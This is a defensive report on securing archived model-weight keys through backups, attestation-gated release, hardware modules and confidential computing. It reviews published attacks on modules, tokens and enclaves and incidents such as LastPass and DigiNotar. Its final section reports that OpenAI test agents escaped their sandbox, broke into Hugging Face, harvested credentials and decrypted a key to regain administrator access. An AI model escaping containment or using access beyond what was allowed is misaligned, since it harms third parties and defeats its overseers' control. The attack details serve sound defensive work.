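In the January-to-June example, staff destroyed W to avoid overwriting 2 TB of ciphertext wherever it was stored. That works only if no copy of W or of the plain data key survives. AWS, for example, keeps a deleted backup for seven days, during which the customer can restore it.

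Securosys, a manufacturer that also runs modules as a cloud service, keeps daily backups for 10 days. During certain maintenance work, it also makes encrypted copies on USB drives, which it stores offline and deletes within 180 days. A copy made on 15 January could survive until 14 July, so a developer that destroyed W on 10 March couldn't be sure the model was gone until four months later.

Each extra copy makes erasure less certain. If, for illustration, staff have a 1% chance of missing any one copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m copies survives is 1 − 0.99ᵐ, or about 5% for five copies and 18% for 20. A forgotten backup system could make the true figure much higher. Splitting the key helps, because destroying any three shares in a 3-of-5 scheme leaves too few to rebuild it, provided nobody has kept a reassembled copy.

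A promise to preserve models is a reason to keep more copies and to delay their deletion. Those 20 copies make accidental loss very unlikely if they are in different places. AWS's seven-day wait before deletion delays a company under a court order to delete, but it can rescue one whose administrator has deleted the wrong backup. It also gives the company time to respond to sabotage, since an intruder who erases every copy of a 32-byte key has destroyed the model. Destruction should therefore require a quorum and a waiting period, just as restoration should.

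Automatic deletion removes old credentials, but it can also remove the last copy of an archived key. AWS's *delete_backup* lists a "NeverExpires" field in CloudHSM's backup records. This field apparently exempts a backup from automatic deletion, so a developer may want to set it for its archive. An auditor checking a claim of erasure would look for backups with that setting.

The conflict is easier to manage if each model has its own wrapping key and its own backups. The developer can then erase one model on a court's order without affecting the others. If one backup holds the keys of 20 models, the developer can erase one key only by making a new backup of the other 19 and then deleting the old one.

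### Releasing a key only to a measured program

With envelope encryption, even a well-run restoration normally ends with an unencrypted data key in the memory of an ordinary computer. Attestation-gated key release is meant to protect this last step by having the key service give a data key only to an approved program running on trusted hardware.

AWS provides this through Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on its rented servers. (They are unrelated to the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves.) Following AWS's guide, a developer would proceed like this:

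1. The developer archives the weights by envelope encryption, with the wrapping key in AWS's key-management service.
2. It builds the program that will handle the weights and notes its measurement, which is a hash of the program's image.
3. It writes that measurement into the wrapping key's policy as a condition for decryption.
4. At restoration, the program starts in an enclave and obtains a signed attestation document containing its measurement and a public key.
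5. The program sends this document to the key service with the wrapped data key. The service compares the measurement with the policy.
6. If they match, the service unwraps the data key and encrypts it under the program's public key. Only the private key inside the enclave can decrypt the reply.

The server hosting the enclave relays the messages but can't read the data key. A request without a valid attestation document fails, as AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains. CloudTrail records the measurements, so an auditor can later see which program made each request.

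The developer has to decide how narrowly to define the approved program. A hash of the exact image is strictest, but any software update changes it, so an archive would have to preserve a working copy of the old program for decades or change the policy when it needs the key. Anjuna, a company that sells enclave software, describes two other measurements. One identifies the certificate that signed the program, which allows updates but lets anyone who controls the signing key approve a malicious version. The other identifies one particular rented server, so it is a poor choice for an archive that should outlast that server.

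The attestation condition is easy to bypass by mistake. If a customer doesn't write a policy, AWS supplies a default one that gives the customer's account full access to the key, including permission to decrypt. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings, looks for the condition on every rule that allows a sensitive operation, because one rule without it is enough for an intruder. Amazon's account-wide permission system is a less visible route. If the key's policy accepts permissions from that system, an account administrator can write one that avoids the condition, according to Anjuna's *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*. Anyone with authority to edit the key's policy can also remove the condition altogether, so these changes need a quorum as well.

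Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes how Azure releases a key from its module to a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to isolate a program from the other software on the machine. The owner writes the release policy when creating the key. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, before releasing the key, the module compares this policy with signed claims about the receiving environment and encrypts the key under the environment's RSA key.

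AWS's wrapping key stays in the service, so a compromised program gets the data key it asked for. On Azure, the program gets whichever key the owner made releasable. If that is the archive's wrapping key, the program can open every model that key protects. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* notes that the feature works only for keys marked exportable, which conflicts with a rule that archived wrapping keys must never leave their modules. A developer could keep the archive's key non-exportable and use secure release for a separate key that protects one model. Because the transfer is encrypted with RSA, someone who records it could also decrypt it with a future quantum computer.

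Azure can make a release policy permanent, according to Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. This stops an insider from loosening it. For an archive, the approved environment and the attestation service that verifies it must also still exist when somebody needs the key. A permanent policy that specifies today's processors could make the key impossible to release in 20 years.

### Confidential inference

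A program that releases a model for use needs protected accelerators as well as a protected processor, because the heavy computation happens on the accelerators. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a design for confidential inference, which means running a model so that even the people operating the machines can't see the weights or the users' data. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, summarises their paper and compares the hardware available for confidential inference.

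The design assumes that attackers fully control every machine in the system, including those hosting the protected environments. In the preferred arrangement, the accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and encrypts its output. For accelerators without this feature, the paper describes a bridge from a protected environment on the main processor, but acknowledges that the bridge isn't completely secure.

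Based on public documentation, elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA's accelerators had built-in protection of this kind, but Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon. The paper therefore shows that Anthropic has thought in detail about releasing weights to protected hardware, but not that it runs its models this way or that its archive follows the design.

According to elsiejang1's account, RAND's Security Level 4 requires the weights to be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the protected environment and never stored anywhere else. That key is lost with the hardware, so an archive meant to last decades needs a separate key, and restoration has to include re-encrypting the weights for the hardware that will run them.

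### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads on protected hardware, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed format for the conditions under which a model's key may be released. It is an open, pre-1.0 specification. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, gives the main description in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, so the account of how it works is a vendor's claim.

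The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the programs and hardware allowed to receive their key. The model's builder and the key's custodian both sign it. When a program requests the key, the custodian's broker service sends it a single-use challenge. The program replies with attestation evidence tied to that challenge and to a temporary public key. If the evidence matches the manifest, the broker encrypts the model key under the temporary key, so someone who relays another machine's evidence cannot read the model key.

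OPAQUE designed this for builders who let customers run confidential models on their own infrastructure, but the two signatures would also suit an archive whose keys pass to another organisation. The broker is configured in advance with the identity of the manifest it should accept. This should prevent a simple rollback, in which an attacker presents an older manifest that has a valid signature but approves a flawed program. But a broker restored from an old backup could still accept the old manifest. The broker also stores the model key, so it needs the same protection as any other key store.

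The published tests do more to show that the logic works than that it is secure. In Siddique's example, the broker released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused one with a changed measurement. The example used artificial evidence and no real weights or protected hardware. The public suite of 91 tests also uses artificial certificates and omits the cryptographic checks on accelerators (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers, but this is the company's report of its own trial.

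### After the program has the key

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique acknowledges that attestation doesn't remove a key-export function from an approved application. RAND's requirements address this by allowing only audited, signed code that outputs the model's responses and never the weights or the key. The code must be audited before the developer approves its measurement, because the key service can't assess whether a program is safe.

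Cancelling a program's permission stops the next release, but doesn't take back a key already in its memory. The Weight Custody Manifest tries to limit this by making authorisation expire. The program must renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe the key. Daily renewal would limit an uncompromised program to about one more day of use after cancellation. A compromised program could ignore the deadline, and an operator who controls the machine's clock might postpone it. Siddique cautions that a change of status in the software doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory.

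A developer can make a leaked key less useful by keeping the archive's data key away from the program that serves the model. A small, separately audited program could decrypt the archived weights in a protected environment and re-encrypt them under a temporary key for the serving hardware. If the serving program leaked the temporary key, a thief who had copied the encrypted archive years earlier still couldn't decrypt that copy. This design requires another pass over 2 TB of data and an audit of the second program.

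## Laboratory attacks on modules and attested processors

All these designs depend on hardware working as its maker promises. An export rule is useless if the module doesn't enforce it, and so is an attestation that an impostor can sign. Researchers test this by buying devices and trying to extract the keys. None of the experiments below targeted an archive of model weights, and several used cheaper devices than a developer would choose for one. The experiments are still the best guide to which safeguards have failed and therefore need a second safeguard behind them.

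### Tokens that gave up their keys

PKCS#11 also runs on security tokens, the USB sticks and smart cards that people use to log in or sign documents. Bortolozzo, Focardi and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, tested 17 commercial models. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions. Steel (2011), a co-author of the paper, later reported that 10 of 18 models were vulnerable in a talk titled *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan*.

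The team's program, Tookan, first queried a token to determine which commands and attributes it supported. It then built a model of the token from the responses, and a model checker searched the model for a series of permitted commands that would reveal a protected key. Tookan ran any such series on the token itself to confirm that the attack worked. The attacker needed only to send commands to the token, which any program on the user's computer can do once the user has entered a PIN.

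Many of the failures were crude. secgroup, the project's research group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, lists the first attack that Tookan found on each of the ten vulnerable tokens:

| First attack found | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The token returns the value of a sensitive key to any program that asks for it | 6 |
| Wrap-then-decrypt with a symmetric key | 2 |
| Wrap-then-decrypt with a public key and its private key | 1 |
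| The token returns the value of a non-extractable key | 1 |

On the first six tokens, setting every attribute correctly would not have protected the key, because the tokens ignored the "sensitive" setting. An owner can check for this failure with one command and a dummy key that has the same attributes as the real one.

Every token in the sample that could wrap a sensitive key was vulnerable, and the rest avoided attack only because they lacked that function. This is a problem for an archive that stores its key in wrapped form. Bortolozzo and colleagues showed that safe wrapping was possible by building a secure configuration into a software token without adding any new cryptography to the standard.

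Steel told the conference that all seven manufacturers of vulnerable tokens had at least five months' notice before publication. RSA registered the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and issued an advisory. Aladdin sent a two-page response. The others did little more than ask who else was vulnerable. Some manufacturers were patching their tokens by 2011, but it is unclear how many of the flaws they eventually fixed.

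Full-sized modules have had interface flaws too, so buying one does not rule them out. Focardi and Luccio trace the first such flaw to the early 1990s, when Longley and Rigby found a weakness in an unnamed device that turned out to be an Eracom module used in the cash-machine network. Other researchers later attacked modules from Visa, IBM and Prism.

### Attacks generated to fit a configuration

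An attack written for one owner's module often fails on another's because the keys and permissions differ. In *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, Biehl and Künnemann (2024) automated the work of adapting attacks to each module by extending ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols. When the extended version finds an attack on a model of the device, it also writes a working program that carries out the attack.

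They tried this on PKCS#11, on the cryptographic functions built into web browsers, and on the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware module from the Swedish-American company Yubico. The generated programs worked in all 18 configurations. ProVerif took less than a twentieth of a second for each PKCS#11 configuration, 1 to 40 seconds for the YubiHSM 2, and up to about five minutes for the browser functions. An undergraduate wrote the models for all three in two months.

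Biehl and Künnemann deliberately put a vulnerable key in every configuration, so the perfect score doesn't mean that most modules are vulnerable. They also ran the PKCS#11 attacks on a software token that didn't support the trusted and wrap-with-trusted attributes. Focardi and Luccio's five rules rely on both attributes, so the results are no evidence against the rules.

The YubiHSM 2 experiments are more relevant to an archive. This module includes a key's permissions in the wrapped copy and authenticates them, much as researchers have long wanted PKCS#11 to do. It also distinguishes wrapped keys from other ciphertext, so an attacker can't simply use the module's decryption command on a wrapped key. But both protections depend on the wrapping key staying secret.

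In one configuration, the attacker knew the value of a wrapping key that could import keys but not export them, and the attacker's account couldn't create wrapping keys. The attacker prepared a new key outside the module, gave it permission to export other keys, wrapped it under the known key and imported it. The module accepted the forged permissions because the encryption was correct, and the attacker used the new key to extract the target key.

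Yubico's design lets owners limit the permissions of imported keys, but this configuration allowed too many. Yubico had no single bug to patch. An archive should remove a leaked wrapping key from every module that accepts imports under it, even if nobody uses that key for exports any more.

### A module compromised from its host computer

In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger, a company that makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, presented the most serious published attack on a full-sized module. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) summarises the technical details. The module was a card plugged into a server. The attacker controlled the server but had no password for the module and didn't need to touch the card, so Ledger describes the attack as remote.

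The researchers inspected the module using a feature that let customers install their own code. They found that its main process ran with full privileges on a version of Linux released in 2009. They then fuzzed the module, randomly altering bytes in example commands from the documentation and watching for crashes. They found about 14 memory-corruption flaws, one of which let them run their own code on the module without logging in.

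The researchers could then bypass the module's export rules, because they controlled the software that enforces them. They disabled the login check, copied the entire flash memory and recovered the single key that encrypted every sensitive value in it. They could have obtained an archive's wrapping key from that module even if its owner had made the key non-extractable and required two people to log in.

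The researchers also found a way around the check on firmware signatures. This allowed them to install a backdoor that survived later updates, and to make the module's random numbers predictable. Both have consequences for an archive:

- An update is not enough if an attacker reached the module first. The owner has to replace the module and treat every key in it as stolen.
- A key generated from predictable random numbers stays predictable after it moves to sound hardware. An archive could copy such a key through three generations of modules without removing the weakness.

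A developer should therefore record which module generated each archived key and which firmware version the module was running. If someone later discovers a flaw in that version, the developer can use the record to identify which keys to replace.

*A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, identifies the attacked device as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2. Its maker, Gemalto, confirmed this on 10 June 2019. The module had a government-recognised security certificate at the time of the attack. ProtectServer, whose split-component backups are described above, is now a Thales product line.

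The maker fixed all the flaws, and Ledger says it did so quickly. The flaws should persist only in modules that never received the update, but an updated module could still contain a backdoor installed before the update. CERT-EU considered it plausible that modules in critical infrastructure already contained similar backdoors.

Entrust, a rival manufacturer, told its customers that its nShield modules were not vulnerable. According to Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, this is because the modules load only signed code, block rollback to older firmware and run customers' programs in an isolated environment. Surdhar adds that Entrust's PKCS#11 software runs on the host computer, outside the module.

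These are good reasons to expect Ledger's attack to fail, but they come from a competitor's own investigation. An nShield module still has to interpret commands from its host, and a flaw in the code that does this could cause similar damage.

An archive can protect its module by leaving it disconnected, which a payment network cannot do. If custodians attach the module to a dedicated computer only for restorations, an attacker has to compromise that computer beforehand and wait. A disconnected module still needs firmware updates. Ledger's fuzzer altered bytes at random, and a developer should assume that attackers with capable AI models will search for flaws more cleverly. That is another reason not to leave archived keys in hardware whose maker no longer fixes flaws.

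### EUCLEAK

A device can perform every command correctly and still leak a key through a side channel, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab described one, EUCLEAK, in a cryptographic library from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips.

The flaw affects ECDSA, a common method of signing data with elliptic curves. One step in the calculation took slightly different amounts of time for different secret numbers. Roche could work out the private signing key by recording a chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. He developed the method on an older smart card from Feitian, demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci login token, and found the same weakness in two newer Infineon chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security evaluations.

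YubiHSM 2 modules with firmware older than version 2.4.0 were also affected, according to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024). To attack one, a thief would need the module, specialised equipment and a credential that allows signing with the targeted key. Yubico rated the flaw moderate, at 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

Newer Yubico devices use the company's own library. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on devices it has sold, and it had no active replacement programme, so the older ones remain vulnerable. Infineon had a patch ready when NinjaLab published, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed a security evaluation.

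*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment made in its own laboratory. This is still well beyond an ordinary thief's abilities, but the people who want a frontier model's weights may be able to hire such a team.

EUCLEAK threatens the signatures that protect a restoration, but it doesn't reveal AES keys, so it would not directly expose an archive's wrapping key. An insider who borrowed an approver's older YubiKey and knew its PIN might copy an elliptic-curve signing key, return the token and approve a request months later. The approver would still have the token and no reason to suspect anything, so three valid approvals would no longer show that three approvers had agreed.

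If a YubiHSM 2's owner has set up their own elliptic-curve key for attestation, an attacker who copies it could also falsely certify that a key made elsewhere came from the module. Yubico recommends RSA keys for attestation, and either RSA or Ed25519, an unaffected elliptic-curve method, for signing. A developer could also issue new tokens to its approvers, at very little cost compared with that of the weights.

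### Attacks on the memory bus

Processors used for attestation-gated key release encrypt an isolated program's data before storing it in memory, but the memory is on removable boards. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory board and its slot.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the interposer does | Protected environments attacked | Cost of equipment |
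|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The costs come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, and from CyberInsider, which notes that the TEE.fail team used second-hand parts.

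WireTap and TEE.fail exploit memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. If a location can hold only 16 different values, an attacker can learn which ciphertext stands for each one and then look up later values without breaking AES. Intel accepts that WireTap and Battering RAM can be used against the processor's attestation keys, which sign reports of what the processor is running.

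Battering RAM actively interferes with the memory. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and passes the start-up checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the researchers' website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). On Intel SGX, this gave the researchers access to protected data in unencrypted form. On AMD's system, it broke attestation even on fully patched machines.

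TEE.fail showed that current hardware is also vulnerable. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to compromise the kernel, the core of the server's operating system, but the attack itself takes about three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted some attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With those keys they could also defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators, because NVIDIA's scheme depends on a protected environment on the main processor.

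### A valid attestation from the wrong machine

A thief with a stolen attestation key can run a program on an unprotected computer and sign a statement that an approved program is running on protected hardware. The statement can include the correct measurement, the right answer to the custodian's challenge and a public key that the thief created. It passes the checks of the custodian's service, which then encrypts the model's data key under that public key and releases it to the thief.

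If the service accepts any genuine processor of an approved type, a thief can buy one second-hand and attack it at home to steal its attestation key, however secure the developer's data centre is. The thief would still need the wrapped data key and a way to reach the service, but an insider or an intruder with a stolen account might have both.

The 2025 experiments undermined attestation from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, whose hardware OPAQUE used in its trial of the Weight Custody Manifest. Azure's secure key release also depends on processor attestation, so a developer needs to check which processors its release policy accepts. The experiments did not cover AWS's Nitro Enclaves, so they don't show whether those enclaves are vulnerable.

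### When the host is the adversary

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such physical attacks are outside the protection it offers. It says its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel says it explained these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to register a vulnerability. Its announcement about the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change that position. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media.

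Intel's answer is a fair description of the product, and it is adequate for a developer that runs the servers in its own building and vets everyone who can open them. Attestation still helps such a developer against an intruder on the network, who can't install an interposer.

It doesn't serve an archive whose cloud host is not fully trusted. The developer uses attestation there to avoid relying on the host's staff, who can open the servers. The Battering RAM researchers think brief access would be enough, SecurityWeek reports, and they name rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement among the possible attackers. They add that someone could tamper with memory boards during manufacture or shipping. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the technology was designed to shield data even from the cloud provider and that this promise "doesn't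 fully hold up in practice".

Some newer Intel processors can check the integrity of memory cryptographically, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This check probably wouldn't stop TEE.fail, because an interposer that only reads memory traffic makes no changes for it to detect. Intel lists the processor generations that have this feature among those TEE.fail affects.

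The other remedy is to find out who controls the machine. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says a machine's owner can identify it by its certificate. A key service could then refuse any machine the developer hasn't listed. This would block an attestation key extracted from a second-hand server, but not one that the host's staff had extracted from a listed server.

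A list of approved machines is inconvenient for a service that runs on thousands of servers, but an archive needs only one machine for a few days, perhaps once in several years. The developer can choose that machine when someone requests a restoration, inspect its memory boards, keep it in a room the developer controls, and add it to the list for that week only.

Some attacks do not require physical access. Unmitigated Risk, a personal security blog, lists several that need no interposer, including CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. The blog is a weaker source than the research papers, but its list is relevant because a hostile host controls the server's software as well as its hardware.

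A service should therefore require more than a valid attestation before it releases a key. If it releases keys automatically to any program with a valid attestation, a thief with a forged one can collect the data keys for 20 archived models as fast as the service can answer. If a quorum of custodians has to approve each model separately, the thief gets at most the one data key they have just approved. The wrapping key should stay in a hardware security module, whose memory is inside a tamper-resistant case.

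### Devices that nobody has attacked in public

Outside researchers have attacked only a few of the products an archive might use. Ledger explains that hardware security modules are expensive and kept in secure places, so independent teams seldom examine them. The company found "almost no independent information" about their security. If a developer finds no published attack on its own module, the most likely explanation may be that nobody outside the manufacturer has examined it.

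The token results can't fill this gap. Bortolozzo and colleagues didn't draw a random sample, and they counted models instead of devices in use. Even in a random sample of 18, ten failures would fit a true failure rate between about a third and three quarters. That range would apply only to tokens on sale around 2010, which are a poor guide to today's hardware modules.

A published flaw is also a poor reason to avoid a manufacturer. After Ledger's work, the updated ProtectServer had 14 fewer flaws, while a competitor that no outsider had tested might have had just as many. A developer choosing a module can ask each manufacturer which outside teams have attacked the current firmware, how much access they had and what they found. A manufacturer that describes several flaws and when it fixed them has given a more useful answer than one that reports none.

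## Incidents in which keys were taken, misused or lost

None of the incidents below is a confirmed theft of an archived model-weight key. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and collected many credentials and keys. OpenAI's technical report mentions no theft of weights or of the keys that protect them, but doesn't expressly rule it out. The report also can't show whether another developer has lost such a key.

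The other cases come from a password manager, an email service, a certificate authority and an election. They involve different kinds of key, which affects how far each case applies to an archive of weights.

### LastPass: encrypted backups and the keys to them

LastPass sells a password manager that stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault". In 2022 it ran its main service from its own data centres and kept backups in cloud storage, which LastPass (2022) described as physically separate from its production systems. Reading the backups required an access key for the storage service and two decryption keys. A developer that stores encrypted weights with an outside provider has a similar arrangement.

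The theft went as follows:

1. In August 2022, an intruder stole source code and technical information from LastPass's development systems and used it to target another employee, according to the company's notice, quoted in Security Boulevard's *More Details of LastPass Breach* (2023).
2. This employee was one of four engineers who had the decryption keys, Dark Reading reports. The intruder exploited a flaw in a media player on the engineer's home computer and installed a program that recorded keystrokes.
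3. The program captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed a multifactor login check, as Uptycs' *LastPass security breaches 2022* explains. The intruder could then open the engineer's company vault.
4. The intruder exported the vault's contents. A decision by the Canadian privacy regulator Alberta OIPC quotes LastPass as saying that these included notes with both the access keys and the decryption keys for the production backups.
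5. The intruder copied the backups, including one of customers' vaults.

LastPass had kept its backups apart from its production systems, but one vault held everything needed to fetch and decrypt them, so the intruder didn't have to break any encryption. LastPass had logging and alerts switched on, but Uptycs, a security vendor, notes that the intruder's valid credentials made the activity hard to recognise as malicious. Investigators could still reconstruct the route from the home computer to the backups, which Microsoft could not do for the intrusion in the next case.

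A non-exportable wrapping key in a hardware module would have prevented this form of theft. The engineer's vault could then have contained a login for the module but not the key, and requiring a second person's approval could have stopped the intruder from using that login.

Giving four people a complete set of keys also means that a thief can steal it from any one of them. If each set had a 2% chance of theft, as in the earlier quorum table, the chance of at least one being stolen would be almost 8%, compared with a 0.23% chance of losing the two shares needed in a 2-of-4 quorum.

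The thief also stole encrypted backups of several other products from LastPass's parent company, GoTo, but had a key to only some of them, according to Security Boulevard. Using a separate wrapping key for each model would limit an archive's losses in the same way.

### Storm-0558: a key that should have been retired

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which confirm that a user has already proved their identity. Anyone with the key could forge a token for another person's account.

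The main public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents. It reports that the victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys manually and infrequently, and stopped entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for the age of active keys, so its systems still accepted the 2016 key two years after its planned retirement. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the group use it to enter government and business mailboxes too.

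As of March 2024, Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its staff had investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider during the key's creation to the use of a quantum computer that could break public-key encryption.

In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the key had most probably come from a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program fails. According to this account, a dump containing the key had moved from the isolated signing system to a debugging system on the corporate network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until 12 March 2024. It still considered an operational error of this kind the leading hypothesis, though it had no evidence that one had occurred.

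The crash-dump theory is unproven, but a weight archive should still guard against keys leaking this way. If the computer used for a restoration crashes and sends a memory dump to its maker or an internal support team, the dump may contain the unencrypted data key. Staff can prevent this by turning off crash dumps on that computer and keeping it disconnected from networks.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that automatic key replacement, or an alert about ageing keys, would have ensured the 2016 key was no longer valid in 2023. Replacement works for signing keys because Microsoft controls the systems that accept the signatures. It gives less protection if a wrapping key is stolen, because the thief can use the key offline.

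After Microsoft invalidated the key, any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders, which helped the company trace them. An archive can use this reasoning from the start, because its wrapping keys have so few legitimate uses that staff can treat any unwrap without a matching approved request as a possible theft.

Missing logs were the main reason Microsoft couldn't explain the theft. The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggests ten years or more for some especially valuable logs. Even ten years may be too short for a weight archive, because a stolen key to the archive can stay useful for longer.

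The Board also recommends storing keys in isolated systems, with dedicated hardware modules where feasible. It accepts that conventional modules may not be able to handle the scale of some cloud services, but an archive that unwraps a few keys a year doesn't have this problem.

The stolen key belonged to the consumer login system, and the Board does not link the theft to Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM. But whether the group had taken other keys was still unresolved in March 2024. A customer that relies on Microsoft's internal controls should ask what the company has found since then.

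### DigiNotar: keys misused inside their modules

In 2011 an intruder took control of all eight certificate servers at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that kept its signing keys in hardware modules. Investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates, and SecurityWeek reports that others may exist. The certificates made it possible to impersonate hundreds of websites, including Google and Skype. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, somebody used false certificates for almost two months to spy on email and web browsing in Iran.

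According to CIO, an operator had to insert a smartcard to activate the relevant key in its module before anyone could issue a certificate, so control of the servers alone was not enough. Once it was active, an intruder on the server could request signatures without extracting the key.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the security company Fox-IT's report to the Dutch interior ministry on the DigiNotar breach. According to the report, as quoted in Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, DigiNotar could produce no records of whether or when staff had used smartcards to activate the keys. The exception was the card for a server that issued certificates for retail payments; that card had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion.

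Staff had most likely activated the other keys for routine work and left them active, but nobody can confirm this without records. The intruder had also altered log files on the servers, so the surviving logs were unreliable.

Export rules would not have helped DigiNotar, because the intruder could use the keys without removing them from their modules. If the modules had deactivated each key after a short period, the intruder would have had less time to use it. Requiring an operator to approve each certificate at the module would have been a stronger safeguard, provided the operator could see what the module was about to sign. DigiNotar also needed a log that the servers' administrators could not edit.

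An archive faces the same danger during a restoration. Suppose custodians activate a wrapping key on Monday to recover one model and leave the key active until Thursday. If it protects 20 models, an intruder on the connected computer has three days to unwrap the other 19 data keys. The custodians can avoid this by staying with the module, approving one unwrap and deactivating the key before they leave.

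DigiNotar did not report the attack immediately, and it went bankrupt. Browser makers and the Dutch government could limit the damage by withdrawing trust in its certificates, but there is no similar remedy for stolen weights.

### A lost share in a cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost access to the result of its election in 2025. According to IACR, it used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts votes. Three trustees each held a private key, and all three had to take part to decrypt the tally.

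Moti Yung, one of three trustees for an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), lost his key. In an announcement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association called this an honest mistake and said it was technically impossible to recover the result. It decided to repeat the election and let any two of the three trustees decrypt the votes.

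The original rule prevented two trustees from colluding to read individual votes, as its designers intended, but it also meant that any one trustee could accidentally make the result unreadable. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

This is the best documented of the failures described here. The association knew which key was missing, who had held it and what the loss prevented. A 2-of-3 quorum or a well-protected backup of each trustee's key would have avoided the failure. A trial decryption before voting began would have revealed the loss only if the key was already missing.

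The trustees had to keep their keys safe only until the election ended, and voting was due to last about a month. The custodians of a weight archive may need to keep theirs safe for decades, and losing them would be more serious. Members of an association can vote again, but a developer that repeats a training run gets a new model, which may behave differently from the one it promised to preserve.

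### AI agents that collected credentials

The July 2026 incident began during an internal OpenAI test of its agents' hacking abilities. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their test tasks.

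OpenAI reports that the agents obtained production credentials, private keys and signing keys, some of which gave them access to further systems. On 19 July, agents also read 956 entries from OpenAI's own secrets store, a service that keeps passwords and keys for other software. OpenAI names a few of the secrets but doesn't say whether any of them gave access to stored weights.

Another event that day resembled an unauthorised restoration. Earlier activity had left an encrypted signing key in a storage area that anyone on the system could read, together with the material needed to decrypt it. Agents running a different model found both, decrypted the key and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI could have prevented this by replacing the key after the original theft, but had not yet discovered the theft. The key was neither archived nor in a hardware module, but the case shows that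 encrypting a key gives little protection if the means to decrypt it are stored with it.

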